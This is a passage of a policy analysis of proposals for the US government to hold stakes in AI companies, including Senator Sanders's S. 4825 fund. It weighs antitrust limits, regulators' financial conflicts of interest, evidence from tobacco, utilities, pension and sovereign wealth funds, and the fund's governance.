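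Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids the same person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions for small overlaps. A public fund therefore could not put the same representative on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. American Action Forum cites Section 8 when it says that common ownership is "generally illegal" under federal law, but this is an overstatement. The section restricts who can be a director or officer, and any fund that tracks the S&P 500 owns shares in hundreds of competing companies.

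It could try sending a different person to each board. The Justice Department has argued that an investment firm that does this still breaks the rule, because the firm itself is the "person" on both boards. That argument may not work against the government. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the US Postal Service was part of the government and so could not be sued under antitrust law. A commission inside the Treasury would probably have the same protection.

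The main safeguard against coordination would therefore have to be the bill's own ban. It bars the commission from using its votes or governance rights in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing AI companies, or has that effect. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals. The clause does not specify who would enforce it, and it does not clearly stop representatives from sharing what they learn. If they all reported to the commission, it could know every company's prices and release dates in advance.

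The ban may also be too broad. In the earlier example of ten racing companies, a company that paused for three months of safety tests had a 61% chance of losing its lead. A fund with directors on all ten boards could press every company to wait, so that none would fall behind by testing. This could be the most valuable thing a common owner did for public safety. But the bill appears to forbid it, because a joint delay is coordination among competitors. Congress could make an exception for safety tests, but that would give the companies an excuse to delay cheaper products together.

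## How a financial stake affects the government as regulator

A government that owned part of AI companies would still write their safety, privacy and competition rules, and many of those rules cost companies money. If Congress banned training on private messages, for example, a company's products might get worse and its share price might fall. A public fund that owned shares would then lose money, and officials who had plans for that money might weaken or delay the rule.

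*The Shareholder's Brake*, from the pseudonymous newsletter scenarica, describes a hypothetical case in which the public owns 5% of OpenAI and a safety agency wants to delay a new model for six months. If the delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the public's $42.6 billion stake would lose about $4.3 billion. (The newsletter mistakenly puts the loss at just over $2 billion.) The manager of the fund holding the stake would have a duty to point out this loss. Each time this happened, the safety agency could lose a little influence, even if nobody was corrupt.

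According to the newsletter, the conflict is worse for AI than for banks, because a bank's regulator and its shareholders both want it to stay solvent. This overstates their agreement, since shareholders often dislike the rules that keep banks solvent. Still, an AI regulator may have to stop a company from selling a profitable product altogether, which bank regulators seldom do.

### How much of a loss the government already bears

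Defenders of public stakes reply that the government already depends on these companies. *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the objection very weak because the whole economy already relies on AI companies doing well. The government also taxes their profits, so it loses revenue whenever a rule reduces them.

Simple arithmetic can test this reply. Suppose a rule costs a company $100 of profit before tax. At a corporate tax rate *t*, the government collects $100 × *t* less in tax and shareholders lose the rest. If the public owns a fraction *s* of the shares, it also bears that fraction of the shareholders' loss. The government's part of the whole loss is therefore roughly

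*t* + *s*(1 − *t*).

| Public stake | Government's part of a $100 loss, at 21% tax | The same, if the company never pays tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21.00 | $0 |
| 5% | $24.95 | $5.00 |
| 50% | $60.50 | $50.00 |

A 5% stake raises the government's exposure by less than a fifth, so the defenders can reasonably reply that OpenAI's suggested gift would not transform the government's finances. That reply does not work for Senator Sanders's bill, which would almost triple the exposure. OpenAI pays no income tax while it loses money, but it can use today's losses to reduce its tax later, so its true figures lie between the two columns.

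Owning shares also gives the government a reason to favour one company over another, which taxing both at the same rate does not. Suppose an antitrust ruling moves $10 billion of yearly profit from OpenAI to Google. If both pay 21% tax, the treasury collects the same amount as before. If the public owns 5% of OpenAI and none of Google, its share of after-tax profit falls by $395 million a year. If it owns half of OpenAI, its share falls by $3.95 billion. A fund with equal percentage stakes in both companies would earn the same whichever one made the profit. It would still lose if the ruling made AI cheaper for customers, or if a start-up outside the fund took the business.

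Baker's plan to replace the corporate tax with a 21% government stake in every corporation would not add to the government's financial conflict of interest as a regulator. The government would bear $21 of each $100 loss, as it does now through the tax. Because the plan covers every corporation, it also gives officials no financial reason to favor AI companies over others.

### Separating money from control

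Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier would nationalise the laboratories if investors abandoned them, but oppose taking half of them while they prosper. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they share Senator Sanders's aims of spreading the money and giving the public influence, but would pursue the two separately. They would raise the money through taxes, and mention a tax on AI use and Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy data centres use. To give the public influence, they would rely on regulation and on a public AI model that private ones had to match.

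Critics fear that a public fund with shares in AI companies would push the government to remove regulations and suppress competition. If Nvidia's market value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the fund's Nvidia shares would double too, so its managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They add that American public pension funds already put returns ahead of using their shares in the public interest.

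Their preference for taxes is only partly convincing, because a profits tax that raised as much as the senator's shares would leave the government just as exposed to a fall in the companies' profits. To match a 50% stake on top of the present tax, Congress would have to tax profits at 60.5%, and the government would then lose $60.50 in revenue for every $100 that a rule cost the companies. A tax on data centres' energy would also raise less if a safety rule closed some data centres.

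A better reason to prefer taxes is that they create no official whose job is to raise a company's share price. A share price can also fall within minutes of a rule being announced, which gives the rule's opponents a large loss to quote that day, whereas lost tax revenue appears slowly and is hard to separate from other changes in revenue. According to scenarica, Anthropic refused to discuss giving up equity and suggested taxing the AI sector to pay for a "digital dividend". It may have seen these advantages, but it could also have acted out of self-interest, since a tax takes no shares from its founders.

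Free-market critics would reject the stake and most of the new taxes. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, a Cato Institute article, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule against a company the government partly owns, and that a procurement office might buy from it for the wrong reasons. They also ask whether a stake could give agencies access to user data they could not otherwise get.

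R Street supports its warning about capture with the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board in the late 1970s, decided that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. But the board owned no airline shares, so its history shows that regulators can come to serve an industry without a financial stake in it. This weakens the case for blaming ownership and for expecting private ownership to prevent capture.

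### What a company might get for a 5% gift

Several writers think a company that gave the government a small stake would be buying political protection. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, calls a stake of 1% to 5% potential "political insurance" and says it may be cheaper for a company than punitive regulation or a break-up. Prospect, a British magazine, suggests Altman might also hope for a ban on Chinese competitors in return. Sanders and Schneier believe AI billionaires expect favourable policy worth more to them than the stock they give away.

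Shareholders could plausibly gain by giving the government a small stake in their company if this made costly regulation less likely. Shareholders who give away 5% break even if the company becomes about 5.3% more valuable, because 95% of 105.3 is about 100. If there is a 20% chance of a regulation that would halve the company's value, the company is worth on average 90% of what it would be worth without that risk. If the gift cut the chance to 10%, the average would rise to 95%, and the shareholders' remaining 95% of the company would be worth slightly more than the whole company was before. If they gave away half the company, its value would have to double for them to break even, but removing the risk entirely would raise it by only about 11%.

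Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, suspects OpenAI has a more immediate motive. In the Patterson and Mallaby podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, he argues that the company wants to show investors that the government is on its side and will help it win contracts. That could raise OpenAI's share price before its stock market listing, even if no regulator ever did it a favour.

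None of this protection is enforceable. OpenAI could hardly sue a president who took the shares and regulated the company anyway, and the next president might feel no gratitude. The government's financial motive would also be weak, since a 5% stake adds only about $4 to its part of a $100 loss. If the gift did protect OpenAI, the reason would probably be political, because a president who had announced a partnership with the company would be embarrassed to see it fail.

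### Intel since the government bought in

Intel is the best American test of whether the government helps a company it partly owns. In the summer of 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asked the Trump administration to drop a planned 100% tariff on imported chips. Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick told him they wanted Intel to make some of Apple's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in 龙's *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*. Apple got its exemption after promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars more in the United States, and Trump later announced that Apple would use Intel's chips.

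The government has stayed closely involved with Intel. The company's chief executive visits Washington about once a month to meet Commerce Department officials, and its finance chief briefs the department every quarter. Patterson and Mallaby cite a New York Times report that Lutnick also called other technology leaders, including Musk, to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips.

Officials used the government's power over tariffs to find customers for Intel, a company in which the government was buying a stake. But the talks with Apple took place around the time of the purchase, and the administration already wanted more chips made in the United States, so it might have lobbied for Intel without owning a share. These reports also don't describe anyone relaxing a safety or competition rule for Intel. They suggest that the government might seek customers for OpenAI if it owned a stake,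 but they don't show how it would act as OpenAI's safety regulator.

Officials can also use their position to get favours from a company. The threat over U.S. Steel's plant in Illinois is one example, and the Intel stake may be another. Court documents suggest that the Commerce Department told Intel the deal was not open to negotiation, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. The documents come from Intel shareholder Richard Paisner's suit against the company's board and the department, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

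An AI company could give a politician more valuable favours than a steel company could, such as a chatbot that gives favourable answers about him. Huddleston and DeHaven expect a president to describe pressure for such favours as looking after the public's investment. Their own example shows that a president can apply pressure without the government owning shares. When Anthropic refused to change its product to suit the Pentagon, the government labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" instead of buying from another supplier. Shares would give a president a more respectable reason to contact a company, and shareholder votes would let him punish a refusal without going to court.

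### Evidence from other industries

The largest comparison of how regulators treat public and private bodies covers pollution and drinking water. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) used official records on 3,102 American power plants, 1,009 hospitals and 4,277 water utilities. It compared public and private facilities in the same state and year, and controlled for factors such as size, past violations and local poverty. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) summarizes the main differences between public and private facilities.

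| | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
| Failures to test or report on water properly | 29% more likely |
| Fines for power plants and hospitals that broke the rules | 20% less likely |
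| Formal action against water utilities that broke the rules | 3% less likely |

These are relative differences, and some are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking clean air rules in a typical year, so 9% more means roughly one extra facility in a hundred.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics and budgets. A private utility can pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public one may need politicians to approve higher charges. Fining a public hospital takes money from the public the regulator is meant to protect, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close the US Navy. Public bodies can also appeal to allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered species, then got an exemption from Congress.

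Only part of this applies to AI companies. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and the federal and state regulators who were lenient with them earned nothing from their profits. If the public owned 5% of OpenAI, the company would still compete for customers and could still raise its prices. The point about fines does apply when the public's stake is large. If the public owned half of a company, a $1 billion fine would cost private shareholders only $500 million, so the government would have to double the fine to cost them the full $1 billion.

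Some evidence also counts against the general pessimism about public managers. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* that motives other than money may make managers of public sewage works respond more strongly when regulators act.

European telephone companies are a closer match, because many were publicly traded but still partly state-owned. *Regulation and state ownership* (2005) examined the prices that regulators set from 2000 to 2004 for rivals to connect to these companies' networks. It found weak evidence that regulators favored companies with state owners, and the effect faded as countries made their regulators more independent. This is the most encouraging evidence that a government can own a stake in a company and still regulate it effectively, though it concerns prices rather than dangerous products.

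Tobacco shows how governments behave when they earn money from a deadly product that they also regulate. The governments of seventeen countries and Taiwan own all or part of companies that together make more than half of the world's cigarettes, according to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025). From 2018 to 2023, cigarette sales fell worldwide but rose in China, Egypt and Laos, where state-owned companies dominate. China's government gave its tobacco monopoly a seat on the committee that sets tobacco policy, and let it weaken the Chinese translation of the international tobacco treaty. Japan's government owns just over a third of Japan Tobacco, and its foreign ministry has complained to Bangladesh about higher cigarette taxes, so even a minority stake may be enough to make a government lobby for a company abroad.

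Thailand, by contrast, gives its state tobacco company no seat on the committee that sets tobacco policy. The company's sales halved between 2013 and 2022 as the government raised taxes and required graphic warnings and plain packets. Campaigners also credit political will. A government that cared enough to keep the company off the committee might have passed strict rules anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the separation itself achieved.

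In Ethiopia, state ownership of the tobacco company may have delayed the rules of the tobacco control treaty, but it did not prevent them. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia pre- and post-ratification* lists this ownership among the reasons the country took 11 years to adopt the rules. But Ethiopia ratified the treaty in January 2014 and sold its share of the company only in 2017, as *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference* reports. In Bangladesh, where the state owns part of a tobacco company, Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues (2022), in *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'*, describe stalled guidelines against industry interference and close ties between officials and tobacco companies.

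Selling the companies does not solve the problem either. Smoking rose sharply in several former Soviet countries after they privatised their cigarette monopolies without effective tobacco laws. The Nordic countries use state-owned alcohol shops to reduce drinking, by limiting the number of shops and their hours and by banning discounts. These shops have no private shareholders who might object to lower profits. Trinity College Dublin's *Behind a smokescreen* similarly argues that the owners of state tobacco companies can ignore short-term financial expectations. An AI company with private shareholders would find this harder, although Sanders's bill would protect directors who put public safety ahead of profit.

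Sanders and Schneier say that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate change. Prospect notes that Norway still licenses new oil and gas projects in the Arctic and promises to "not dismantle but develop" the industry. The Effective Altruism Forum post replies that Norway has taken the move to green energy seriously. Both descriptions are fair, since nearly all new cars sold in Norway are electric but the country still produces oil for export.

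Norway is weak evidence for taxing companies instead of owning them, because its tax alone gives the state a large financial interest in oil profits. If a climate rule cost Equinor $100, the state would bear $78 through its 78% tax on those profits, and about $93 once its 67% stake is included. Governments with much smaller interests in oil also license new drilling, so Norway can show that a green reputation and oil income coexist, but not that one weakens the other.

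The United States owned about 60% of General Motors after rescuing it in 2009. The Treasury still held a large stake in 2012, when the Obama administration adopted rules meant to nearly double the fuel economy of new cars by 2025. By contrast, according to scenarica, governments that both own and regulate companies have almost always put their interests as owners first. GM and a dozen other carmakers had accepted the fuel economy rules, so the government did not have to impose them against its own company's wishes. It also planned to sell its shares soon, and finished doing so in 2013. A government with a permanent fund that paid for public services would find it harder to ignore share prices.

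### Slowing down dangerous AI

The government has already slowed a release by an AI company in which it had no stake. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which had crossed the company's own threshold for high cyberattack risk. According to scenarica, OpenAI first gave the model to about 20 vetted partners and said it did not want such limits to become normal. Owning a stake might make officials less willing to intervene this way.

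The larger the government's stake in AI companies, the less it gains financially from a safety delay that reduces their profits. Imagine that a delay would cost the companies $70 billion in pre-tax profit but prevent a cyberattack that might otherwise cost the economy $500 billion. Federal taxes take about 17% of the economy's output, so the attack would cost the treasury about $85 billion. An official who thought only about the treasury would want the delay if the chance of an attack, multiplied by $85 billion, was greater than the treasury's part of the $70 billion.

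| Public stake | Cost of the delay to the government | Chance of attack that would justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14.7 billion | 17% |
| 5% | $17.5 billion | 21% |
| 50% | $42.4 billion | 50% |

An official who counted everyone's losses would act at 14%, since 14% of $500 billion is $70 billion. The public's stake would not change that threshold, because it affects who loses the money, not how much is lost. The table describes the worst kind of official, and it leaves out deaths, which no treasury records as lost revenue. It also omits the harm an attack might do to the AI companies' own shares, which would give a large public owner another reason to prevent one. Still, half-ownership could make a fairly easy decision hard, while a 5% stake would matter only in close cases.

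The Effective Altruism Forum post also argues that a pause in AI development probably would not hurt the companies financially, because their losses come from training ever larger models. If every company stopped training at once, all would save money and none would lose customers to a rival with a newer model. But investors value these companies for their future growth, so their share prices could fall even as their losses shrank. Sanders's fund would also own half of Nvidia, which would sell far fewer chips during a pause.

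A pause that lowered AI share prices by 20% would take $1.4 trillion off his fund. Yearly payments would eventually fall by about $205 a person, or $820 for a family of four. Voters might accept that to prevent a disaster they could see coming. They would be less willing to accept it if the danger was uncertain, and if the pause worked, there would be no disaster to show that it had been needed.

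A stake could also make a government more willing to act, if a public director saw worrying test results that a regulator would have missed. A small voting stake with one public director would probably do safety more good than harm. A 50% stake would give the government far more control, but also a far stronger reason not to use it.

### Keeping the shareholder away from the regulator

The Thai and European cases suggest that putting the owner and the regulator in separate agencies can help. The United States does not do this now. A CFR list compiled by Jonathan Hillman, who discusses it with Patterson and Mallaby, contains 30 announced government investments worth $26.7 billion. The Commerce Department took part in 17 of the deals and the Defense Department in seven. Commerce also decides which advanced chips American companies may export, and the Defense Department buys from the industries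 it invests in.

Kalash would put any government shares in AI companies into a separate fund, outside every ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The fund's voting rights would be capped or suspended. The companies would get no immunity from antitrust or liability law, no automatic rescue and no preference in government contracts, which agencies would award through open tenders.

Suspending the government's votes would protect companies from political orders, but the government would still want the shares to rise. The formula for the government's part of a loss includes the size of its stake but not its votes, so a passive 50% holding creates as much exposure as an active one. The small stakes Kalash proposes would do more to limit the conflict of interest than his restrictions on voting.

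A ban on preferential contracts is easier to enforce, because losing bidders can read the tender documents and complain. Such a ban would not have covered the pressure on Apple, because Apple was spending its own money. Congress would also have to forbid officials from seeking private customers for companies in the fund, and require them to publish their contacts with those companies.

Even if separate agencies manage the fund and regulate AI companies, the same politicians oversee both. The president can appoint the heads of each. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would decide how to spend the fund's money while also writing the laws that affect its value. This could tempt politicians to avoid safety rules that lower share prices. Basing payments on the fund's average value over five years, as Alaska does, would reduce that temptation, because a rule that cut share prices by 10% would cut the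 next year's payment by only about 2%.

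## Who controls the fund that holds the public's shares

Even if Congress kept the fund separate from the regulators, the fund itself could still undergo institutional capture, in which a public body comes to serve a company, an official or a faction instead of the public. The risk depends on how the fund's managers get their jobs, who can dismiss them, how vague their mandate is, and how much they depend on companies for information and later jobs. Under Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, seven commissioners would run a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, and any four of them could presumably decide how to cast half of the votes in every large American AI company.

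### Appointment

Good qualifications do not guarantee an honest manager. *Political Representation and Governance* (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, 2019) describes Paul Silvester, who controlled Connecticut's pension investments as state treasurer in the late 1990s. He had an MBA and had worked as an investment banker, but he took bribes to put pension money into certain private equity funds, which mostly buy stakes in companies that are not on the stock market. In 1998 the state invested $27.5 million in one of these funds, Keystone Venture V, and got back about 8% of it.

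S. 4825 would at least avoid putting one person in charge. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them.

| Who writes the list | Seats |
|---|---|
| Senate majority leader | Chair, labour, AI expertise, public safety or national security |
| Speaker of the House | Vice-chair, fund management, privacy |

The minority party would not write any of the lists, although the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders calls the names on them "bipartisan names provided by Congress". The leaders would only have to consult the minority's senior committee members, and on only five of the seven seats. In 2026 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, so they would have written every list. The bill also sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit a single name, or keep a seat empty by submitting none.

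No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, but a president could fill the other three seats with independents who agreed with him.

Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the bill doesn't stagger them. If the first commissioners took office in mid-2027, their terms would end in mid-2032, and their successors' terms in mid-2037. The president in office from 2029 to January 2033 could choose a whole new commission, while the next president would choose nobody unless a commissioner left early. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14-year terms that end two years apart, so one president can't normally replace them all. Congress could stagger the commissioners' terms too by making the first ones different lengths.

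### Removal

The bill would let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same words once protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump still dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in 2025, and she sued. On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three.

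The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The court held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so any officer who uses it must answer to him, and he must be free to dismiss that officer at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to create independent agencies.

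The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a second case, *Trump v. Cook*, which it decided five to four the same day, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The exception rests on a long tradition of independent monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) says it is unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve can use while keeping this protection.

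Baker bases his main objection to an AI fund on these rulings. In his CEPR article, he argues that Trump can now put anyone he wants in charge of any agency except the Federal Reserve, so a fund would give him more power to steer AI and reward his friends. This overstates the decision, which concerns firing rather than hiring. The Senate would still have to confirm each commissioner, and the lists would narrow the president's choice, although the Justice Department has long argued that such lists cannot bind him. But Baker is right about the danger, because a commissioner whom the president can fire over a vote has good reason to ask the White House how to vote.

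It is unclear whether the ruling would cover this commission, because the court did not fully define executive power. It said an agency exercises such power when it carries out "a congressional mandate against private parties", for example by issuing regulations, judging cases or suing in the government's name. The commission would do none of these things. It would vote as a shareholder, while the Treasury collected the shares and the FTC enforced the break-up rules. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts also accepted that some offices carry no executive power, though his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve.

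A court would probably still strike down the protection. The commission would sit inside the Treasury and use its votes to make private companies pursue goals Congress had chosen, even at their other shareholders' expense. A court could easily see that as a mandate against private parties.

If a court struck out only the members' protection against removal, the commission would keep its powers and the president could fire its members at will. Congress would then find it hard to take those powers back. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, pointed out that a president would probably veto a law that did so, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

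Congress could make firing commissioners less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service mentions two options: requiring a minimum number of members to be present and requiring a larger majority for decisions. Suppose a seven-member commission needed five members present and five votes to act. The president's party could hold only four seats, so it would need at least one other vote. If the president fired the other three commissioners, the remaining four could not act.

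But the fund would then cast no votes, and the private shareholders would decide everything. A president who sided with the companies might be happy with that.

A 2025 bill, the American Sovereign Wealth Fund Exploration Act, would place a 25-member commission in the Federal Reserve System for independence. The commission would study whether the country should have a sovereign wealth fund, according to Rep. McGarvey's office (2025). Congress might put an AI fund there too, but that probably wouldn't protect the fund, since voting on the release of a chatbot has nothing to do with monetary policy. It could also weaken the Federal Reserve's own claim to an exception.

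### Mandate

Managers can do favours more easily when their mandate gives them several goals to choose from. Public pension funds in Ohio exist to pay pensions, but they were almost the only investors in five funds that a Cincinnati firm, Blue Chip Venture Company, started between 1993 and 2000. Andonov and colleagues report that those funds returned an average of −0.2% a year. Alabama's pension fund invested heavily in local golf courses and luxury hotels, and its chief executive defended this by asking who would invest in Alabama if its own people would not.

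Those boards had to stretch their mandates to include helping the local economy, but the commissioners' mandate under S. 4825 already contains the five unranked goals that bind the fund's directors, including worker welfare and environmental sustainability. If an AI company wanted to build a gas-powered data centre in the state of a senator whose vote the president needed, a commissioner who supported it as a favour could cite worker welfare, and one who opposed it could cite the environment. The commission would also have to consult the Secretary of Labor, a member of the president's cabinet.

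Norway's fund has one main financial goal, the highest possible return at an acceptable risk, so anyone can compare its results with the market. If an AI fund had only that goal, favours would be easier to spot, but its managers would have more reason to resist costly safety tests. It might be better to keep several goals and rank them. Congress could also make the commission explain each vote, since the bill only requires it to publish what it voted on and how.

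### Information and later jobs

The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen, and its premier sits on the company's supervisory board. In October 2015, weeks after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light, Premier Stephan Weil sent the company a draft of a speech about the scandal before delivering it to the state parliament. He later said that Volkswagen had only corrected facts and legal points. Even so, he relied on the company he was supposed to supervise on the public's behalf to check what he said about it. This dependence would be worse with an AI company, since few people outside the AI labs can tell whether a company has tested a model properly.

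A company can also offer officials jobs. Darleen Druyun, a senior buyer for the US Air Force, negotiated a job with Boeing while negotiating with it over tanker aircraft. She later admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to her future employer. In 2004 a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison.

S. 4825 deals fairly well with conflicts of interest among the commissioners. They could not have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, could not own shares in one, and could not take a job with one for five years after leaving. But the bill's job bans do not cover the commission's staff or the representatives it would send to company boards. A representative could approve a chief executive's pay and go to work for her a month later, unless another ethics law prevented it.

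The bill caps staff pay at roughly $185,000 a year, far less than AI laboratories pay experienced researchers, so many staff would probably expect to move to a laboratory. Extending the five-year ban to staff would remove that temptation, but few experts would then take the job. Higher pay and a shorter ban might work better.

The chair would have unusual power over what the other commissioners knew. She could hire and fire most staff without following civil service rules, so analysts who gave the commission unwelcome advice could lose their jobs. The bill requires the commission to approve the executive director's appointment, but not his dismissal.

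### What happens when politicians invest public money

Andonov and colleagues measured how politicians affect the returns of American public pension funds. They matched the boards of 212 funds to 13,559 private equity investments made from 1990 to 2011. Each investment has a clear starting year, so they could tell who sat on the board when the fund made it. They compared returns across boards with different mixes of members, adjusting for the starting year and the size of the fund and its board.

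The average board had about nine members, so ten percentage points is roughly one seat. The comparison board gives that seat to an appointed member of the pension plan.

| Who holds ten percentage points more of the board | Difference in yearly return |
|---|---|
| Government officials whom another official appointed | 0.91 points lower |
| Government officials who sit there because of their office | 0.52 points lower |
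| Pension plan members whom other members elected | 0.2 to 0.4 points lower |
| Private citizens whom officials appointed | No reliable difference |

The average investment returned 10.4% a year. At that rate, $100 grows to $269 in ten years, compared with $248 if the return is 0.91 percentage points lower.

Lack of financial experience explains much of the poor performance of elected plan members, but not that of the officials. The officials favoured funds in their own states and small funds with few other investors, which accounts for some of the gap. Campaign money seems to matter too. An extra $100,000 from the finance industry to politicians on the board of a $10 billion fund was associated with returns 0.24 points lower.

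This evidence is observational, so poor returns might have led some states to change their boards. But most states set the make-up of their boards long before private equity became important, and Andonov and colleagues found the same pattern in 47 funds whose board structure had not changed since at least 1985. They also found it when comparing funds within the same state. They could not fully adjust for risk, which is hard to measure in private equity, and their results do not cover ordinary shares or bonds.

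An AI fund that received its shares as a tax would not have to pick investments, so politicians would have fewer chances to pick badly. They could still influence which shares it sold and how it voted. S. 4825 doesn't bar current government officials from becoming commissioners, and it even specifies that commissioners who already work for the government get no extra pay. Congress could make a simple improvement to the bill by reserving the seats for private citizens, whose presence on pension boards did no measurable harm in the study.

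Politics seems to affect sovereign wealth funds in a similar way. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) studied 2,662 acquisitions and other large direct investments that 29 funds made from 1984 to 2007. It compared funds with and without politicians in their management, and funds that did and did not rely on outside managers.

Funds with politicians in their management made 45% of their deals at home, compared with 31% for the others. Funds that relied on outside managers made only 8% at home. When Bernstein and colleagues gave larger deals more weight, having politicians in management raised the probability of a home investment by 41 percentage points.

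Politicians also seemed to buy when prices were high. They chose industries with price-to-earnings ratios about four points higher than those of the industries other funds chose, and those ratios then fell by about 4% over the next year. Among the smaller number of deals in listed companies, their investments did 16% worse over the following six months.

These results are suggestive at best. Only seven of the funds had politicians in their management, and seven Asian funds made over three-quarters of the deals. The researchers knew how each fund was run in 2008 but not in earlier years, and they say they could not separate cause from effect. A test based on companies' earnings instead of share prices showed no significant difference. The sample also leaves out Norway's fund, which avoided private equity.

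The evidence matters most for a fund that buys AI shares on the market or sells them to diversify. If politicians tend to buy shares that are already expensive, a fund that started buying during an AI boom could lose a lot of public money.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway tries to keep politicians out of investment decisions. Parliament sets the framework for the country's $2.1 trillion fund, the finance ministry writes detailed rules, and the central bank, Norges Bank, invests the money. A Council on Ethics used to recommend excluding certain companies from the fund, for example because they contributed to serious human rights abuses, and the bank made the final decision.

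That arrangement came under pressure in August 2025, when the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American manufacturer whose bulldozers Israel had used in Gaza. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund’s ethical divestments*. On 4 November, parliament voted to suspend ethical exclusions while it rewrote the rules. Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) reports that the minority Labour government needed conservative votes to pass the measure, which let the fund keep its shares in Microsoft and Amazon.

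Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the Caterpillar decision would set a precedent for selling technology shares worth as much as $230 billion, about 11% of the fund, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that those shares had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality".

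The Norwegian Ministry of Finance announced in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) that the government had appointed a committee to review the rules. Under interim rules, the Council on Ethics passes information about companies to the bank but no longer recommends excluding them.

Norway's politicians changed the fund's ethics rules once those rules seemed to threaten its most profitable shares, some of which are in companies that an American AI fund would also hold. But parliament changed a general rule in a public vote, and no minister secretly told the bank which shares to keep. Norwegians who disagree with the change can see which parties supported it and vote against them.

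In Alaska, politicians have mostly fought over the yearly dividend. State law contains a formula for it, but in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, which cut the payment to $1,022 a person. A state senator sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that legislators have to approve the money each year and that a governor can veto it. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to pay the full formula amount, but legislators refused to fund it. They have since bargained over the amount each year, and it fell from $1,702 in 2024 to $1,000 in 2025.

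Alaska's fund itself has been safer because the state constitution bars legislators from spending its principal without a vote of the people. S. 4825 contains no such barrier. An American AI fund could therefore face yearly fights over payments, as Alaska does, as well as political pressure over how it votes its shares.

### The Santiago Principles

The main international standard for such funds is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary guidelines that a group of governments with sovereign wealth funds agreed on in 2008. Under these guidelines, each fund should publish its purpose, legal basis and rules for withdrawing money, and keep the government's role as owner separate from the managers' decisions. Managers should invest on financial grounds or disclose any other aims.

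Nobody can fine a fund for ignoring the principles or make a government follow them. One principle says that funds should publish relevant financial information. An Abu Dhabi official co-chaired the group that wrote the principles. But Bernstein and colleagues found that the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority's recent annual reports gave only its average returns over 20 and 30 years, which do not show how the fund did in any particular year.

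S. 4825 would meet some of the disclosure standards, since it states the fund's goals and requires the commission to publish its votes. McGarvey's study commission would have to consult the principles before writing its report. The principles could help journalists and voters notice capture, but they could not stop a president from firing commissioners or Congress from spending the money.

### Protecting the fund from politicians and keeping it answerable to voters

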